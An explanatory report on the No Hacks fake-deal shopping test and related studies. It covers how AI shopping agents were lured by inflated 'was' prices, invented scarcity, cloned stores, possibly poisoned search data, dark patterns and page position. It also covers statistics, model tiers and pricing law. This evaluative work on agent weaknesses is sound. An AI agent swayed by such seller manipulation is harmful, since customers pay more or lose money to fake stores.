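# How nine AI models differed in the No Hacks fake-deal shopping test

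## AI shopping agents, fake deals and model tiers

An AI shopping agent is a language model that searches for, compares and chooses or buys products for a person. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. The chatbots ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Gemini (Google) and Claude (Anthropic) run on language models. People who use a shopping agent need it to recognise fake deals, which are offers that sellers make look like bargains when they are not.

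*AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Slobodan Manic, 2026) reports the No Hacks test, in which nine models from the three companies went Christmas shopping 6,156 times. They bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of cases, and only Claude Opus never did. Anthropic sells Opus alongside other models at different prices, and the result is interesting largely because it bears on whether large, expensive models shop better than small, cheap ones.

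### From request to purchase

A language model reads and writes text, and most current ones also read images. It needs ordinary software around it to open a shop's website or pay for anything. In a test, this surrounding layer is the test setup, and it includes the instructions, the tools and the form in which products appear.

A shopping task starts with a request, such as one for wireless headphones under $100. The software sends the model this request, the developer's standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model then writes a tool call, a short structured line that names a tool and the search terms. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, the developer's application then runs the tool and returns the result, which becomes part of the text the model reads.

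The model may get back product data, with fields for the name, price, earlier price, rating, stock and seller. It may also get a whole web page, as code or a screenshot, and respond with clicks and keystrokes. OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Terra, one of its mid-range models, for acting on screens this way and for matching product photos to catalogue entries.

Next the model compares the products. Most current models do this partly in written reasoning before they answer, and developers can set how much reasoning to allow. OpenAI's guide lists levels from "low" to "max" for GPT-6.1 Sol. Terra and the small GPT-6 Luna also support "none", which Sol and the top model, GPT-6 Astra, do not. A small model in a shopping test may therefore have been set to reason less than a large one.

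Finally, the model names its choice or, if it has the tools, goes on to the checkout. Few shoppers let an agent go that far yet, and a developer can make the software stop and ask the customer first. The developer's standing instructions can also affect whether the model warns the customer about a problem. For developers who find GPT-6 Astra too quick to ask questions, OpenAI supplies a sample prompt that tells the model not to "introduce unsolicited warnings, disclaimers, approval flows" over hypothetical risks. That instruction is sensible for an office assistant, but in a shopping agent it could discourage the model from mentioning that a price looks wrong.

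A model's only information about a price comes from its input and its training. If a listing gives an earlier price of $199, the text doesn't show whether that figure is real. To find out, the model has to initiate a check of another source.

### Kinds of fake deal

The simplest fake deal is a discount from a price that nobody paid. The seller shows an inflated "was" price beside the asking price and calculates the percentage discount from it.

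Suppose most shops sell a pair of headphones for $75, and one shop lists the same pair at $90, marked "was $300, 70% off". $90 is 70% less than $300, but the buyer pays $15, or 20%, more than the usual price. With a real 70% discount off the usual price, the headphones would cost $22.50.

If a shop asks price *p*, shows a "was" price *w*, and the item ordinarily sells elsewhere for *m*, the advertised discount is *d* = 1 − *p*/*w*, but the real saving is 1 − *p*/*m*. The buyer pays more than the ordinary price when *w* is more than 1/(1 − *d*) times *m*. For a 70% discount, that threshold is about 3.3 times *m*, and the shop in the example inflated the price fourfold.

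An agent that rechecks the percentage will find nothing wrong with it. To spot the fake deal, the agent needs *m*, the price in other listings. If the search results include the same headphones at $75, the test is easy. If they don't, the agent must search again or rely on a general sense of what headphones cost.

In one real case, ChatGPT passed such an offer along to a writer at the security company F-Secure. The writer had seen a suspicious advertisement for a green sweater with sheep on it and described it to ChatGPT, adding part of the shop's name. ChatGPT found the shop and reported that the sweater was on sale for $59.99, down from $199, in a "70% OFF RETIREMENT SALE", with only six left. It also mentioned some negative reviews and advised paying by credit card. The discount again matches the prices (it comes to 69.9%), and the figures that made the offer attractive came from the seller.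 This is a single conversation, reported by a company that sells protection against scams, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

The six remaining sweaters are an example of invented scarcity, in which a seller makes up low stock or a short deadline to hurry the buyer. In a Brown University thesis, Shulman lists scarcity messages among the most widespread nudges in online shops and cites earlier work in which shoppers often failed to notice the influence of such patterns even when they knew the patterns were there. Invented scarcity is harder for an agent to check than a false "was" price, because the agent can compare prices at other shops but only the seller knows how many sweaters are in stock.

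Some offers are suspicious because the asking price is implausibly low. The goods may be counterfeit or may not exist. AARP, the American organisation for older people, describes knockoffs worth less than even the "discount" price that the seller advertises as a once-in-a-lifetime deal. Comparison shopping can do harm in these cases. If a $9 listing is added to the earlier example of the $75 headphones, an agent that always picks the cheapest offer will correctly reject the pair at $90 but buy the pair at $9. To refuse both, it has to treat a price far below the others as a warning, and no fixed threshold separates a good price from an implausible one.

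Very low prices often lead to a fake store, which imitates a real retailer or invents one. ARY News' *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites* describes how ChatGPT gave users links to counterfeit versions of the British retailers Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. The copies offered up to 80% off, took customers' payment details and delivered nothing. The scam-detection service Ask Silver found them, and its spokesperson Anna Jones suggested that somebody might have planted fake pages in the data that ChatGPT draws on. The Russell & Bromley case also has a more ordinary explanation. The retailer went into administration in January 2026 and lost its separate website when Next bought it. Shoppers kept looking for the old site, as Android Authority pointed out, and scammers set up lookalikes.

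AI has also made these stores cheaper to build. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store this Black Friday* (2026) describes scammers who use AI to make convincing copies of real shops, which shopping agents often cannot tell from the originals. Bad spelling used to give such sites away, but a University of Virginia article on a fake shop for the hair-care brand Davines reported no misspellings or clumsy graphics, and on a phone the site looked much like the real one. Analysts at the security firm Netcraft now search the code of suspect sites for leftovers of AI writing, such as forgotten to-do lists and emojis. An agent that reads pages as code might see these leftovers, which human customers never see, but it would need to know what they mean.

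### The rules on reference prices

US and EU law both address false "was" prices directly. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's Guides Against Deceptive Pricing, a shop may advertise a former price only if it offered the product at that price openly and in good faith, for a reasonably substantial period, in the recent and regular course of its business. It need not have sold any at that price. In one example from the guides, a retailer whose pens normally cost $7.50 raises the price to $10 for a few days, expecting few or no sales, then returns to $7.50 and announces a bargain. The Commission regards that claim as false. The guides interpret a general ban on deceptive practices and set no minimum number of days.

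Since May 2022, Article 6a of the European Union's Price Indication Directive has required a shop that announces a price reduction to show the lowest price it charged during at least the previous 30 days, with some exceptions for goods such as fresh food. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the supermarket chain Aldi Süd, that the advertised percentage must be calculated from that lowest price. A shop that had sold headphones for 90 euros all month, apart from two days at 300, could not advertise a return to 90 as a reduction. A separate directive on unfair commercial practices bans false claims that an offer will last only a very short time.

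Neither system requires a shop to be cheaper than its rivals. A seller that charged $300 for the headphones all spring can legally advertise them at 70% off, or $90, but a customer who can get them for $75 elsewhere should still refuse. A careful agent therefore has to check whether the price is good as well as whether the discount is real.

### Model tiers at the three vendors

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each sell a range of models, from small and cheap to large and expensive. A model's place in that range is its tier. Developers pay by the token, which is a word or piece of a word, and the rate is higher for text the model writes (output) than for text it reads (input).

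Anthropic names most of its tiers after kinds of composition. An IBM guide to the Claude models traces the name of the smallest series, Haiku, to the shortness of the poem. Sonnet ranks above Haiku, and Opus above Sonnet. Opus was the top tier for years, and readers who assume it still is will misread the No Hacks result. By November 2026, Anthropic's strongest public model was Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Models overview* recommends Opus 5.5 as the starting point for most work and Fable for the most demanding reasoning and the longest tasks. According to Anthropic's *Claude models explained*, Fable and the restricted Claude Mythos are packages of the same underlying model, and Fable has additional safeguards for general use.

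OpenAI's tiers, from the top, are Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI released new versions of Astra and Sol on November 17, eight days before Manic's article appeared. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. OpenAI describes Terra as fast and efficient, and Luna as the fastest and most cost-effective, for focused, high-volume tasks.

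Google names its Gemini 4 models after chemical elements. *Gemini Developer API pricing* describes Carbon as Google's most capable reasoning model and Neon as a model that combines "frontier-level intelligence" with speed in completing tasks. The other two Gemini 4 models are Argon and the cheaper Hydrogen. Google also continued to sell smaller previous-generation models under the name Flash.

The prices below are in dollars per million tokens. The GPT-6.2 prices come from Rojas (2026), *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, the Luna price from an earlier OpenAI price list, and the Gemini prices from Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing*.

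| Vendor | Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | from $0.10 | from $0.50 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon | $2 ($4 from December 1) | $10 ($20 from December 1) |
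| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | $15 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | $7.50 |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | $3.75 |

These gaps give a business a strong reason to run a shopping agent on a small model. Suppose one complete shopping task, ending in a choice, takes 20,000 tokens of input, mostly product listings, and 1,000 tokens of output. It would cost 10 cents on Opus 5.5 and a quarter of a cent on Haiku 5.5 at its lowest rate, so a million tasks would cost $100,000 on Opus and $2,500 on Haiku. Anthropic fairly points out that a more capable model often needs fewer turns and less thinking, which can make the whole task cheaper even at a higher rate, but Opus would have to save a great many turns to make up for a fortyfold difference in price.

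Ideally, a study of whether bigger models shop better would compare parameter counts. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of size. The three vendors don't publish it for these models, so tier has to serve as a stand-in. This is reasonable within one company's range, since Anthropic refers to Fable as a larger model than Opus, and IBM calls Haiku the smallest series. But tiers show only the order of sizes, and nobody outside Anthropic can say whether Opus is three times the size of Haiku or fifty times.

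Prices don't show how far apart the models are in size. Claude Opus 4.1, an older model, costs $15 for input and $75 for output in Anthropic's list, nearly four times as much as Opus 5.5, but the difference may reflect cheaper computing or stiffer competition as much as any change in size. In November, a promotion made Google's most capable model cheaper than Neon. Prices can't be used to compare sizes across vendors either. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon all cost $2 for input and $10 for output that month, which is no evidence that they are the same size.

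## The No Hacks test and its ranking of nine models

Slobodan Manic, a website consultant, published the test on his site No Hacks, and the trade publication Search Engine Journal republished it on November 25, 2026. In the article's summary, Manic gives the overall fake-deal rate and the rate for only one model, Claude Opus, which was zero. Claude Haiku's rate was reportedly 60%, but that figure isn't in the summary. The nine models can't be fully ranked because the summary also omits rates for the other seven.

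### What the published figures show

Opus came first, and each of the other eight models bought the fake deal at least once. The summary doesn't list the nine models, but if Claude Fable, the tier above Opus, was among them, it did worse than a cheaper model from the same company. The summary also doesn't give a version number for Opus, so Manic may have used Opus 5.5 or an older version. The OpenAI models may have been older too, since GPT-6.2 had only just come out.

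At a rate of 37%, the models bought the fake deal in about 2,280 of the 6,156 runs. The number of runs divides evenly by nine, so Manic may have given each model 684. If he did, the eight models other than Opus averaged about 42%, and if Haiku's rate was 60%, the remaining seven averaged about 39%.

Haiku would then have done worse than the average of those seven, but it wouldn't necessarily have come last. The average would be 39% if four models bought the fake deal 10% of the time and three bought it 78% of the time, and those three would have done worse than Haiku. The average also doesn't show whether OpenAI's models did better than Google's.

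### The shopping task

The summary describes the task only as Christmas shopping and the offer as "obviously fake". It doesn't specify the products, the instructions to the models or what was wrong with the deal. These details affect how serious a failure each purchase was, because some fake deals can be spotted from the list alone and others only with a further search. "Obviously" suggests that the models could already see the evidence, but that is Manic's judgement, and the summary gives no rate for human shoppers as a comparison.

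It is also unclear whether the models browsed web pages or read a prepared list, and whether "bought" means they completed a checkout or only named a product. *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog* (Manic, 2026) describes an earlier test in which Manic had three Claude models choose from the same 20 products 1,980 times. He may have set up the Christmas test in a similar way.

Repeating the task makes sense because a model can answer the same request differently each time. On Manic's podcast, *No Hacks with Slobodan Manic*, SparkToro co-founder Rand Fishkin presented research that found AI brand recommendations to be highly inconsistent. But a rate from thousands of runs can still hide a pattern if the task varied. If a test had five versions of an offer, a model with a 60% purchase rate might have fallen for each version about six times in ten, or for three versions every time and the other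 two never. The summary doesn't mention any such variations or any reasons the models gave for their choices.

### Manic's business

Manic sells advice on making websites work for AI agents. *About No Hacks* describes his six-month advisory service, which includes calls every two weeks and a written brief each month. He also offers audits and consulting through Web Performance Tools, a company he co-founded in 2024. His "Machine-First Architecture" method covers how a business appears in AI search, how it structures its site and content, and whether agents can complete its forms and checkout.

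His clients therefore run websites, and he benefits when they take shopping agents seriously. A striking result about agents helps his business whichever model wins, so this interest gives him no obvious reason to favour Anthropic. He has complained on his podcast that people who sell AI search optimisation have never tested most of what they sell. He often runs his own tests, and in one episode he contacted the listed web addresses of 135 companies that had endorsed a standard for communication between agents.

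Search Engine Journal's republication adds little independent support for the result. Manic was the publication's chief technology officer from 2013 to 2015, according to his career history, and Search Engine Journal now runs a series of his articles about websites and AI agents.

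## What the gaps can show about size and vendor

The 60-point gap between Claude Opus and Claude Haiku may come from their difference in size, but it could also come from another difference between them or from luck, which is the easiest of the three to check.

### Chance

The estimate below assumes that Manic gave each of the nine models 684 runs, that every run offered the fake deal, and that the runs were independent. Opus bought nothing, but it might still buy occasionally. If its true purchase rate were *r*, the chance of 684 runs without a purchase would be (1 − *r*)⁶⁸⁴. That chance is 5% when *r* is about 0.44%, so Opus's true rate is below about 0.44% with 95% confidence.

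The limit should be a little looser, because Opus drew attention only after coming first of nine models, any of which could have scored zero by luck. A standard correction, which divides the 5% by nine, raises the limit to about 0.76%, or one purchase in roughly 130 runs.

For Haiku, the standard error of a 60% rate over 684 runs is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 684), or 1.9 percentage points. This gives a 95% range of about 3.7 points either way, from 56% to 64%. If only half the runs had offered the fake deal, Haiku's margin would grow to 5.2 points and the uncorrected upper limit on Opus's rate to 0.87%, but the gap would still be far too large to explain by chance.

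Luck could more easily explain the order of the other seven models, which average 39% on the same assumptions. Two models with rates around 39% would have to differ by more than about five percentage points before luck became an unlikely explanation. Second place could also be very close to first. A model that bought the fake deal five times in 684 runs would be hard to tell apart from Opus statistically, and one or two models could have done that well without contradicting Manic's summary.

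### Repeated scenarios

These calculations treat every run as a new problem, but a test with thousands of runs may well repeat a much smaller number of scenarios. A model that refuses an offer once will probably refuse it again, so the second refusal adds less information than a refusal of a different offer would.

If the 684 runs were 36 scenarios repeated 19 times, and each model always made the same choice in the same scenario, the repeats would add no information. Opus would in effect have refused only 36 fake deals, so the upper limit on its true rate of accepting them would rise to about 8%. Haiku's margin of error would rise to 16 points.

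Models usually vary somewhat between repeats, so the truth probably lies between these extremes. The correlation ρ measures how similar repeats are. It is 0 if repeats of a scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if they always match. With *m* repeats of each scenario, *n* runs give about as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. The table applies this formula to 36 scenarios repeated 19 times.

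| Correlation between repeats (ρ) | Equivalent independent runs | Upper limit for Opus | Margin for Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 684 | 0.44% | ±3.7 points |
| 0.2 | 149 | 2.0% | ±7.9 points |
| 0.5 | 68 | 4.3% | ±11.6 points |
| 1 | 36 | 8.0% | ±16 points |

More repeats of the same scenarios would add little information. At a correlation of 0.5, 36 scenarios provide at most as much information as 72 independent runs, even if the tester repeats each one a thousand times. Testing new products and new offers is a better use of the money. Researchers can account for the correlation with cluster-robust standard errors, which treat related runs as a group. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), which reports a series of consumer-choice experiments on AI agents, uses them for its main results.

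Some tests have very few scenarios of a given kind. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) tested agents against dark patterns, which are website designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. It included 57 scenarios with two dark patterns at once, 18 with three and only 4 with four. An agent that resisted all the dark patterns in those last four scenarios could still have a true failure rate of just over 50%.

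Opus and Haiku would still differ clearly if the results were reduced to 36 scenarios, with Haiku buying in about 22 and Opus in none. If the two were equally likely to buy, each scenario in which only one of them bought would be a coin toss, and all 22 would go against Haiku about once in four million tries. With only five scenarios, of which Haiku bought in three, all three would go against it by chance one time in eight. The number of different fake deals in the test therefore matters more than the number of runs, which was 6,156.

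The variety of scenarios also matters. If they all used the same trick, such as an inflated "was" price, even hundreds of them would not show how Opus responds to a counterfeit sold at an implausibly low price.

### Vendor

Opus and Haiku are both Anthropic models, but their rates differed by 60 points, so a customer can't use the vendor's name to predict how well a model will shop. Manic reports that the three Claude models in the earlier Shopify test differed too, never agreeing on the top product.

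One vendor's models could still do better on average. Suppose Manic tested three models from each company, and the third Claude model bought the fake deal in *x*% of its runs. Anthropic's average would be (0 + 60 + *x*) ÷ 3. Nine rates with an average of 37 add up to 333, so the six rival models would average (273 − *x*) ÷ 6. The two averages are equal when *x* is 51, and Anthropic's is lower when *x* is below 51. If *x* were 39, the average for the seven models whose rates are unknown, Anthropic would average 33% and its rivals 39%.

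Anthropic's average can differ from its rivals' combined average by at most about 26 points, whatever the third model's rate. That is less than half the gap between Opus and Haiku. OpenAI's and Google's averages could differ by more, because the published rates limit only their combined average.

Averaging the nine models' separate rates by vendor and then by tier would show which grouping produces the larger spread. If tier made no difference, each vendor's three models would be equally likely to finish in any of six orders, and all three vendors' models would rank from largest to smallest in only one of 216 tests on average. That result would be good evidence that tier matters, although tiers differ in more than size.

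BullshitBench, which measures how often models accept a nonsensical prompt as a reasonable starting point, offers some relevant outside evidence that vendors differ. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every vendor accepted such prompts at least half the time before the third quarter of 2025. Late that year, first Claude Sonnet and then Claude Opus began to push back more than 70% of the time, and Claude moved far ahead of GPT and Gemini.

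A false "was" price loosely resembles a nonsensical prompt. Both require the model to question something in its input, though the prompt comes from its user and the price from a seller. If the habit of questioning nonsensical prompts carries over to shopping, it could have helped Opus, but Haiku's 60% suggests that it doesn't extend equally to every Anthropic model.

The experiments in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* are evidence against a vendor effect. GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models all responded strongly to ratings, prices and persuasive nudges, which the researchers took as a sign of something fundamental to agents built on language models. Models can still differ a good deal in how strongly they show a weakness shared across vendors, as they seem to have done in the No Hacks test.

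### What else separates Opus from Haiku

Opus is the larger model, but Anthropic also trained the two separately and may have used different data and methods. They may have come out months apart, so one could have benefited from newer techniques. They may also have had different reasoning settings in the test.

In the simplest case, these influences add up:

difference in rate = effect of size + effect of training + effect of reasoning setting

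The gap between Opus and Haiku is 60 points, and size could account for all of it or none of it. Running both models another 10,000 times would measure the gap more precisely, but it wouldn't show how much of it is due to size.

Testing more models would help only if their size, training and reasoning settings varied separately. These tend to change together across a vendor's range, because its best model is often its largest and the one that reasons longest. The results of nine models could therefore follow the order of their tiers for reasons that have little to do with size.

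Models above Opus are useful here because they could break the pattern. If Manic included Claude Fable, then Fable must have bought the fake deal at least once, but a single purchase could be luck. If Fable had bought in 20% of its runs, size could hardly be the main reason for Opus's success. OpenAI's Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon would be weaker evidence because they may not be larger than Opus.

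### The case for a size effect

The comparison within Anthropic is good but limited evidence about size. The two models faced the same kind of task and presumably share much of their training approach, but the larger one did far better. The difference is too big to be luck unless the test had only a handful of scenarios.

Size could also plausibly help. To recognise the $90 headphones marked "was $300" as a poor buy, an agent needs other listings or a general sense of prices. Larger models generally retain more facts from training and are better at combining several pieces of information. A small model may rely on the most prominent figure on the page, which sellers make sure is the discount. Opus also did better than Haiku for its users in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an experiment in which Claude models haggled over people's belongings.

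The cause of the gaps may not matter much to a business choosing a shopping agent, because it buys the model's size, training and default reasoning setting together. If Opus refuses fake deals and Haiku doesn't, that is a reason to pay for Opus, even if Anthropic could have made a smaller model behave the same way. The cause matters more to anyone predicting how the next Haiku will behave, or whether another company's large model would do as well as Opus.

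### The case against

*DECEPTICON* (2025) provides the most direct contrary evidence. It examined model size and the amount of reasoning separately, and found that more capable models were easier to manipulate with dark patterns, the opposite of what its researchers expected.

The researchers varied how much OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned by raising the effort setting or the limit on reasoning tokens. The companies don't disclose how these controls work, but the researchers confirmed that higher settings produced more reasoning. The models became more susceptible to dark patterns when they reasoned more. On closer inspection, longer reasoning seemed to give the information in the dark pattern more influence.

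The same could happen with a fake deal. More reasoning helps only if the model makes the right comparison. It might use the extra reasoning to calculate that a drop from $300 to $90 saves $210, and conclude that the headphones are a bargain. Or it might use it to check the other listings and find the pair at $75.

*DECEPTICON* is a limited guide to the No Hacks result. Dark patterns include tricks unrelated to prices, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were old models by November 2026. They also predate the improvement on BullshitBench, so newer models may use their reasoning better. But the experiments show that a model isn't automatically safer to shop with because it is larger or reasons more.

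Size does not explain the timing of that improvement well. Sonnet, the middle tier, began rejecting nonsense before the larger Opus did. If size had been the main obstacle, Opus should have improved first. A change in Anthropic's training is a more plausible explanation, and a similar change could account for Opus's refusals in the shopping test.

The test setup may also contribute to the gap. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* concludes that resistance to dark patterns depends on carefully matching the model to the design of the agent around it. The setup could suit Opus better than Haiku, in which case different software would narrow the 60-point gap.

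Model size is a reasonable guess at the cause of part of the gap, mainly because the task seems to require knowledge and comparison. The evidence for training as a cause is about as good, but neither kind of evidence comes from a test that held the other factor constant.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

The effect of reasoning is the easiest to isolate because a tester can run one model on the same scenarios with reasoning on and off, or at several levels, while size and training stay fixed. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) varied reasoning effort this way across 7,000 shopping sessions with five models, but they studied the order of listings rather than fake deals.

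Testing the effect of size requires several models that differ in little else. Open-weight models, whose makers publish the parameters for anyone to download, are the best candidates because their sizes are public. Meta, for example, released Llama 3.1 in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. If the fake-deal rate fell steadily from the smallest to the largest version under the same setup, size would be the likely cause. This test wouldn't isolate size perfectly, since makers sometimes train small versions partly on the output of large ones, but it would do so far better than comparing Opus with Haiku.

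Testers could vary size and reasoning in the same experiment. Three sizes of one model family, each with reasoning on and off, make six combinations. With 100 scenarios, a fake and a genuine version of each, and five repeats, the total is 6,000 runs, slightly fewer than Manic used. Even if the repeats added no information, 100 scenarios would be enough to estimate a 60% rate to within about 10 points. Testers could also see whether reasoning helps large models but misleads small ones, which separate experiments could miss. They would need a family whose models can run with reasoning on or off.

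The tester should also vary the price of the fake deal, because a small difference in how much extra two models will pay can produce a large gap at a single price. Suppose Haiku will pay up to $12 extra for an item with a large advertised discount, and Opus up to $8. If the fake deal costs $10 more than the same item elsewhere, Haiku will buy it every time and Opus never, so a $4 difference in their limits produces a 100-point gap. At $5 extra both will buy, and at $15 neither will.

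*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes a method for measuring that tolerance. The method treats a sentence in a listing, such as a claim that only a few items are left, as a hidden discount, and expresses the sentence's influence on the agent as an amount of money. The results can differ from a count of purchases. Wording that presented the same facts as a gain or a loss had one of the largest effects in money terms, but at equal prices agents chose products with that wording less often than products with a scarcity claim. The 60-point gap between Opus and Haiku could also shrink or grow with the price of the planted offer.

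### The missing comparison with genuine deals

An agent can avoid every fake deal by refusing every discount. Opus may therefore have scored zero because it could spot this particular fake, or because it was suspicious of anything marked "70% off". A test would have to include genuine bargains to distinguish these explanations.

Refusing every deal would be expensive for customers. Hawkins (2026) reports in *This New Study Shows That 15% Of Black Friday Deals Were Actually Fake* that research by PriceLasso put the share of fake deals at 15%. At that rate, an agent that refused 100 offers would avoid 15 fakes and pass up 85 others. If each of those 85 would have saved the customer $20, refusing everything would save money only if the average fake cost more than $113. A fake store that delivers nothing could cost that much, but an inflated "was" price on a pair of headphones rarely would.

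The test included no genuine deals, so even the ranking of Opus above Haiku is open to question. Suppose Haiku buys 60% of fake deals and 95% of genuine ones, while Opus buys no fakes and only 10% of genuine deals. Haiku would then tell the two kinds apart better, with a gap of 35 points against Opus's 10, and Opus would just be more reluctant to buy. If Opus instead bought 95% of the genuine deals, it would be an excellent shopper, but its fake-deal rate would still be zero.

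Opus could also have avoided the offer for reasons unrelated to the discount. It may have preferred another brand or a product with better ratings. This is quite possible, given how much the Claude models disagreed in Manic's earlier test. If the agents had to open listings one by one, Opus may not always have opened the fake deal. Wadi and Ma found that agents, like people, are less likely to inspect listings further down the page.

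A good control would keep the planted listing the same and change only the evidence around it. In both versions, the listing could offer headphones for $90, marked "was $300", while other shops charge $75 in the first version and $280 in the second. An agent that recognises fake deals will refuse the first offer and buy the second, while one that avoids all discounts will refuse both.

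## Experiments on which product a model picks

Several research groups have tested how changing a price, a rating, a label or the product order affects which product a model picks from a fixed set. None of the experiments included a fake deal, but they measured abilities that an agent needs to refuse one, such as noticing a lower price and giving little weight to a seller's boast. Some also compared large and small models from the same vendor under the same conditions.

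### One plainly better product

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop called ACES. Its results page shows eight listings taken from Amazon, all from one category, such as staplers or toothpaste, in two rows of four. In each run, the software sends the model a screenshot and asks it to choose something that would suit a typical person. The model then puts one product in the cart. The shop has no other pages, so the screenshot contains all the product information.

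The researchers shuffle the products between runs and change prices, ratings and labels at random, so the changes are unrelated to how good a product is. If a model picks a stapler more often when it costs less, the price must be the reason.

The experiments used seven models that were current in 2025 or a little older, all well behind the models on sale in November 2026. The models ran with reasoning off because it slows an agent down, so they might behave differently with it on.

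Each of the first experiments had one right answer. In the price tests, all eight listings were identical except that one cost 1%, 5% or 10% less. In the rating test, one listing was rated 0.1 stars higher than the rest. A model choosing at random would miss the better listing 87.5% of the time. The table gives the share of runs in which each model missed it.

| Model | 1% cheaper | 5% cheaper | 10% cheaper | Rated 0.1 higher |
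|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 36.8% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 6.5% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 5.6% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Newer models were much better at finding the lowest price. Sonnet's failure rate for the 1% discount fell from 63.7% to 0.5% over three versions. Sonnet was Anthropic's middle tier throughout, so a change of tier can't explain the improvement. Newer models were less consistently better at choosing by rating. Sonnet 4 missed the better-rated listing about four times as often as Sonnet 3.7 did, so an upgrade can improve one shopping skill and worsen another.

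Gemini Flash, a small and cheap tier, made the fewest mistakes. GPT-4.1, the largest model in its family, did worse than the newer Flash model on every test in the table, and worse than the older one on every test except the 10% discount, where they tied. This is some evidence against the idea that size determines how well a model shops, but a comparison across vendors can't settle the question while the models' sizes are undisclosed.

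Missing a 1% discount on $75 headphones costs a customer 75 cents. The models' explanations are more worrying than the losses. Some models treated all eight listings as identical. Some noticed the best one but picked another without giving a reason. Others deliberately rejected the cheapest listing, saying they had chosen the "standard" price. Rejecting the cheapest listing is a mistake when the goods are identical, but it would protect a customer from a $9 copy of those headphones. A test that rewards a model for always taking the lowest price therefore can't show whether the model would recognise a fake store.

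When only one product matched the budget, colour or brand named in the request, GPT-4.1 and both Gemini models never failed, and Sonnet 4 failed only on colour, in 3.8% of runs.

### Position on the page

In a second set of ACES experiments, the products differed and there was no correct choice. The researchers made 500 random arrangements for each of the eight categories and gave them to Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They shuffled the products in each arrangement, changed their prices, ratings and review counts, and attached labels such as "Overall Pick" to some products.

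The researchers then estimated a score for each product:

score = position + labels + *a* × ln(price) + *b* × rating + *c* × ln(number of reviews) + the product's own appeal

The chance that a model picks a product is *e* raised to the product's score, divided by the sum of *e* raised to each of the eight products' scores. If the products are identical, their scores differ only in the position terms, which measure the position effect, the change in a model's picks caused only by a product's position. For Sonnet 4, the top row added 1.224 to the score and the second column added 0.557, both relative to the bottom right corner. Sonnet 4 was therefore *e*^1.781, or about 5.9, times as likely to pick a product in the second column of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner.

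Applying the published estimates to eight identical products gives the chances below. Without a position effect, every figure would be 12.5%.

| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, 1st | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, 2nd | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, 3rd | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, 4th | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, 1st | 3% | 13% | 9% |
| Bottom row, 2nd | 8% | 4% | 6% |
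| Bottom row, 3rd | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| Bottom row, 4th | 5% | 4% | 12% |

All three models favoured the top row, but they didn't all pick the same position most often. GPT-4.1 picked the top left product more than a third of the time, Sonnet 4 favoured the two middle columns, and Gemini favoured the right half of the page.

With Sonnet 4, moving a product up a row raised its score by 1.224, slightly more than the 1.125 it lost when its price doubled. The tradeoff was about the same for GPT-4.1. For Gemini, moving up a row made up for a price increase of only about 17%.

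Suppose a $90 pair of headphones with a false "was" price is in the top row, and a comparable $75 pair from another brand is directly below it. On these estimates, the first pair's position would outweigh its 20% higher price with Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, while the cheaper pair would keep a very small advantage with Gemini. Position seems to matter most when products are hard to compare. The result should be different if both listings are for the same headphones, since Sonnet 4 always found the one that was 10% cheaper when the products were identical.

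A tester who always puts the fake deal in the same place will therefore measure the effect of position as well as the model's judgement, and the error will differ between models. Telling the models to ignore position did little to reduce the effect. It also persisted when the researchers replaced the screenshot with a plain list of product data, in which Claude and GPT favoured the first position and Gemini the third.

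The best clue to the cause is that Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row in its preview version and the top row in its official release. The vendor and tier stayed the same, and the size presumably did too, so some detail of the training probably reversed the preference.

An "Overall Pick" badge, which the shop awards, raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to 20% with GPT-4.1, to 24% with Sonnet 4 and to 43% with Gemini. A "Sponsored" label slightly lowered it. A claim that only a few items remained had no clear effect on Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 and made Gemini slightly less likely to choose the product.

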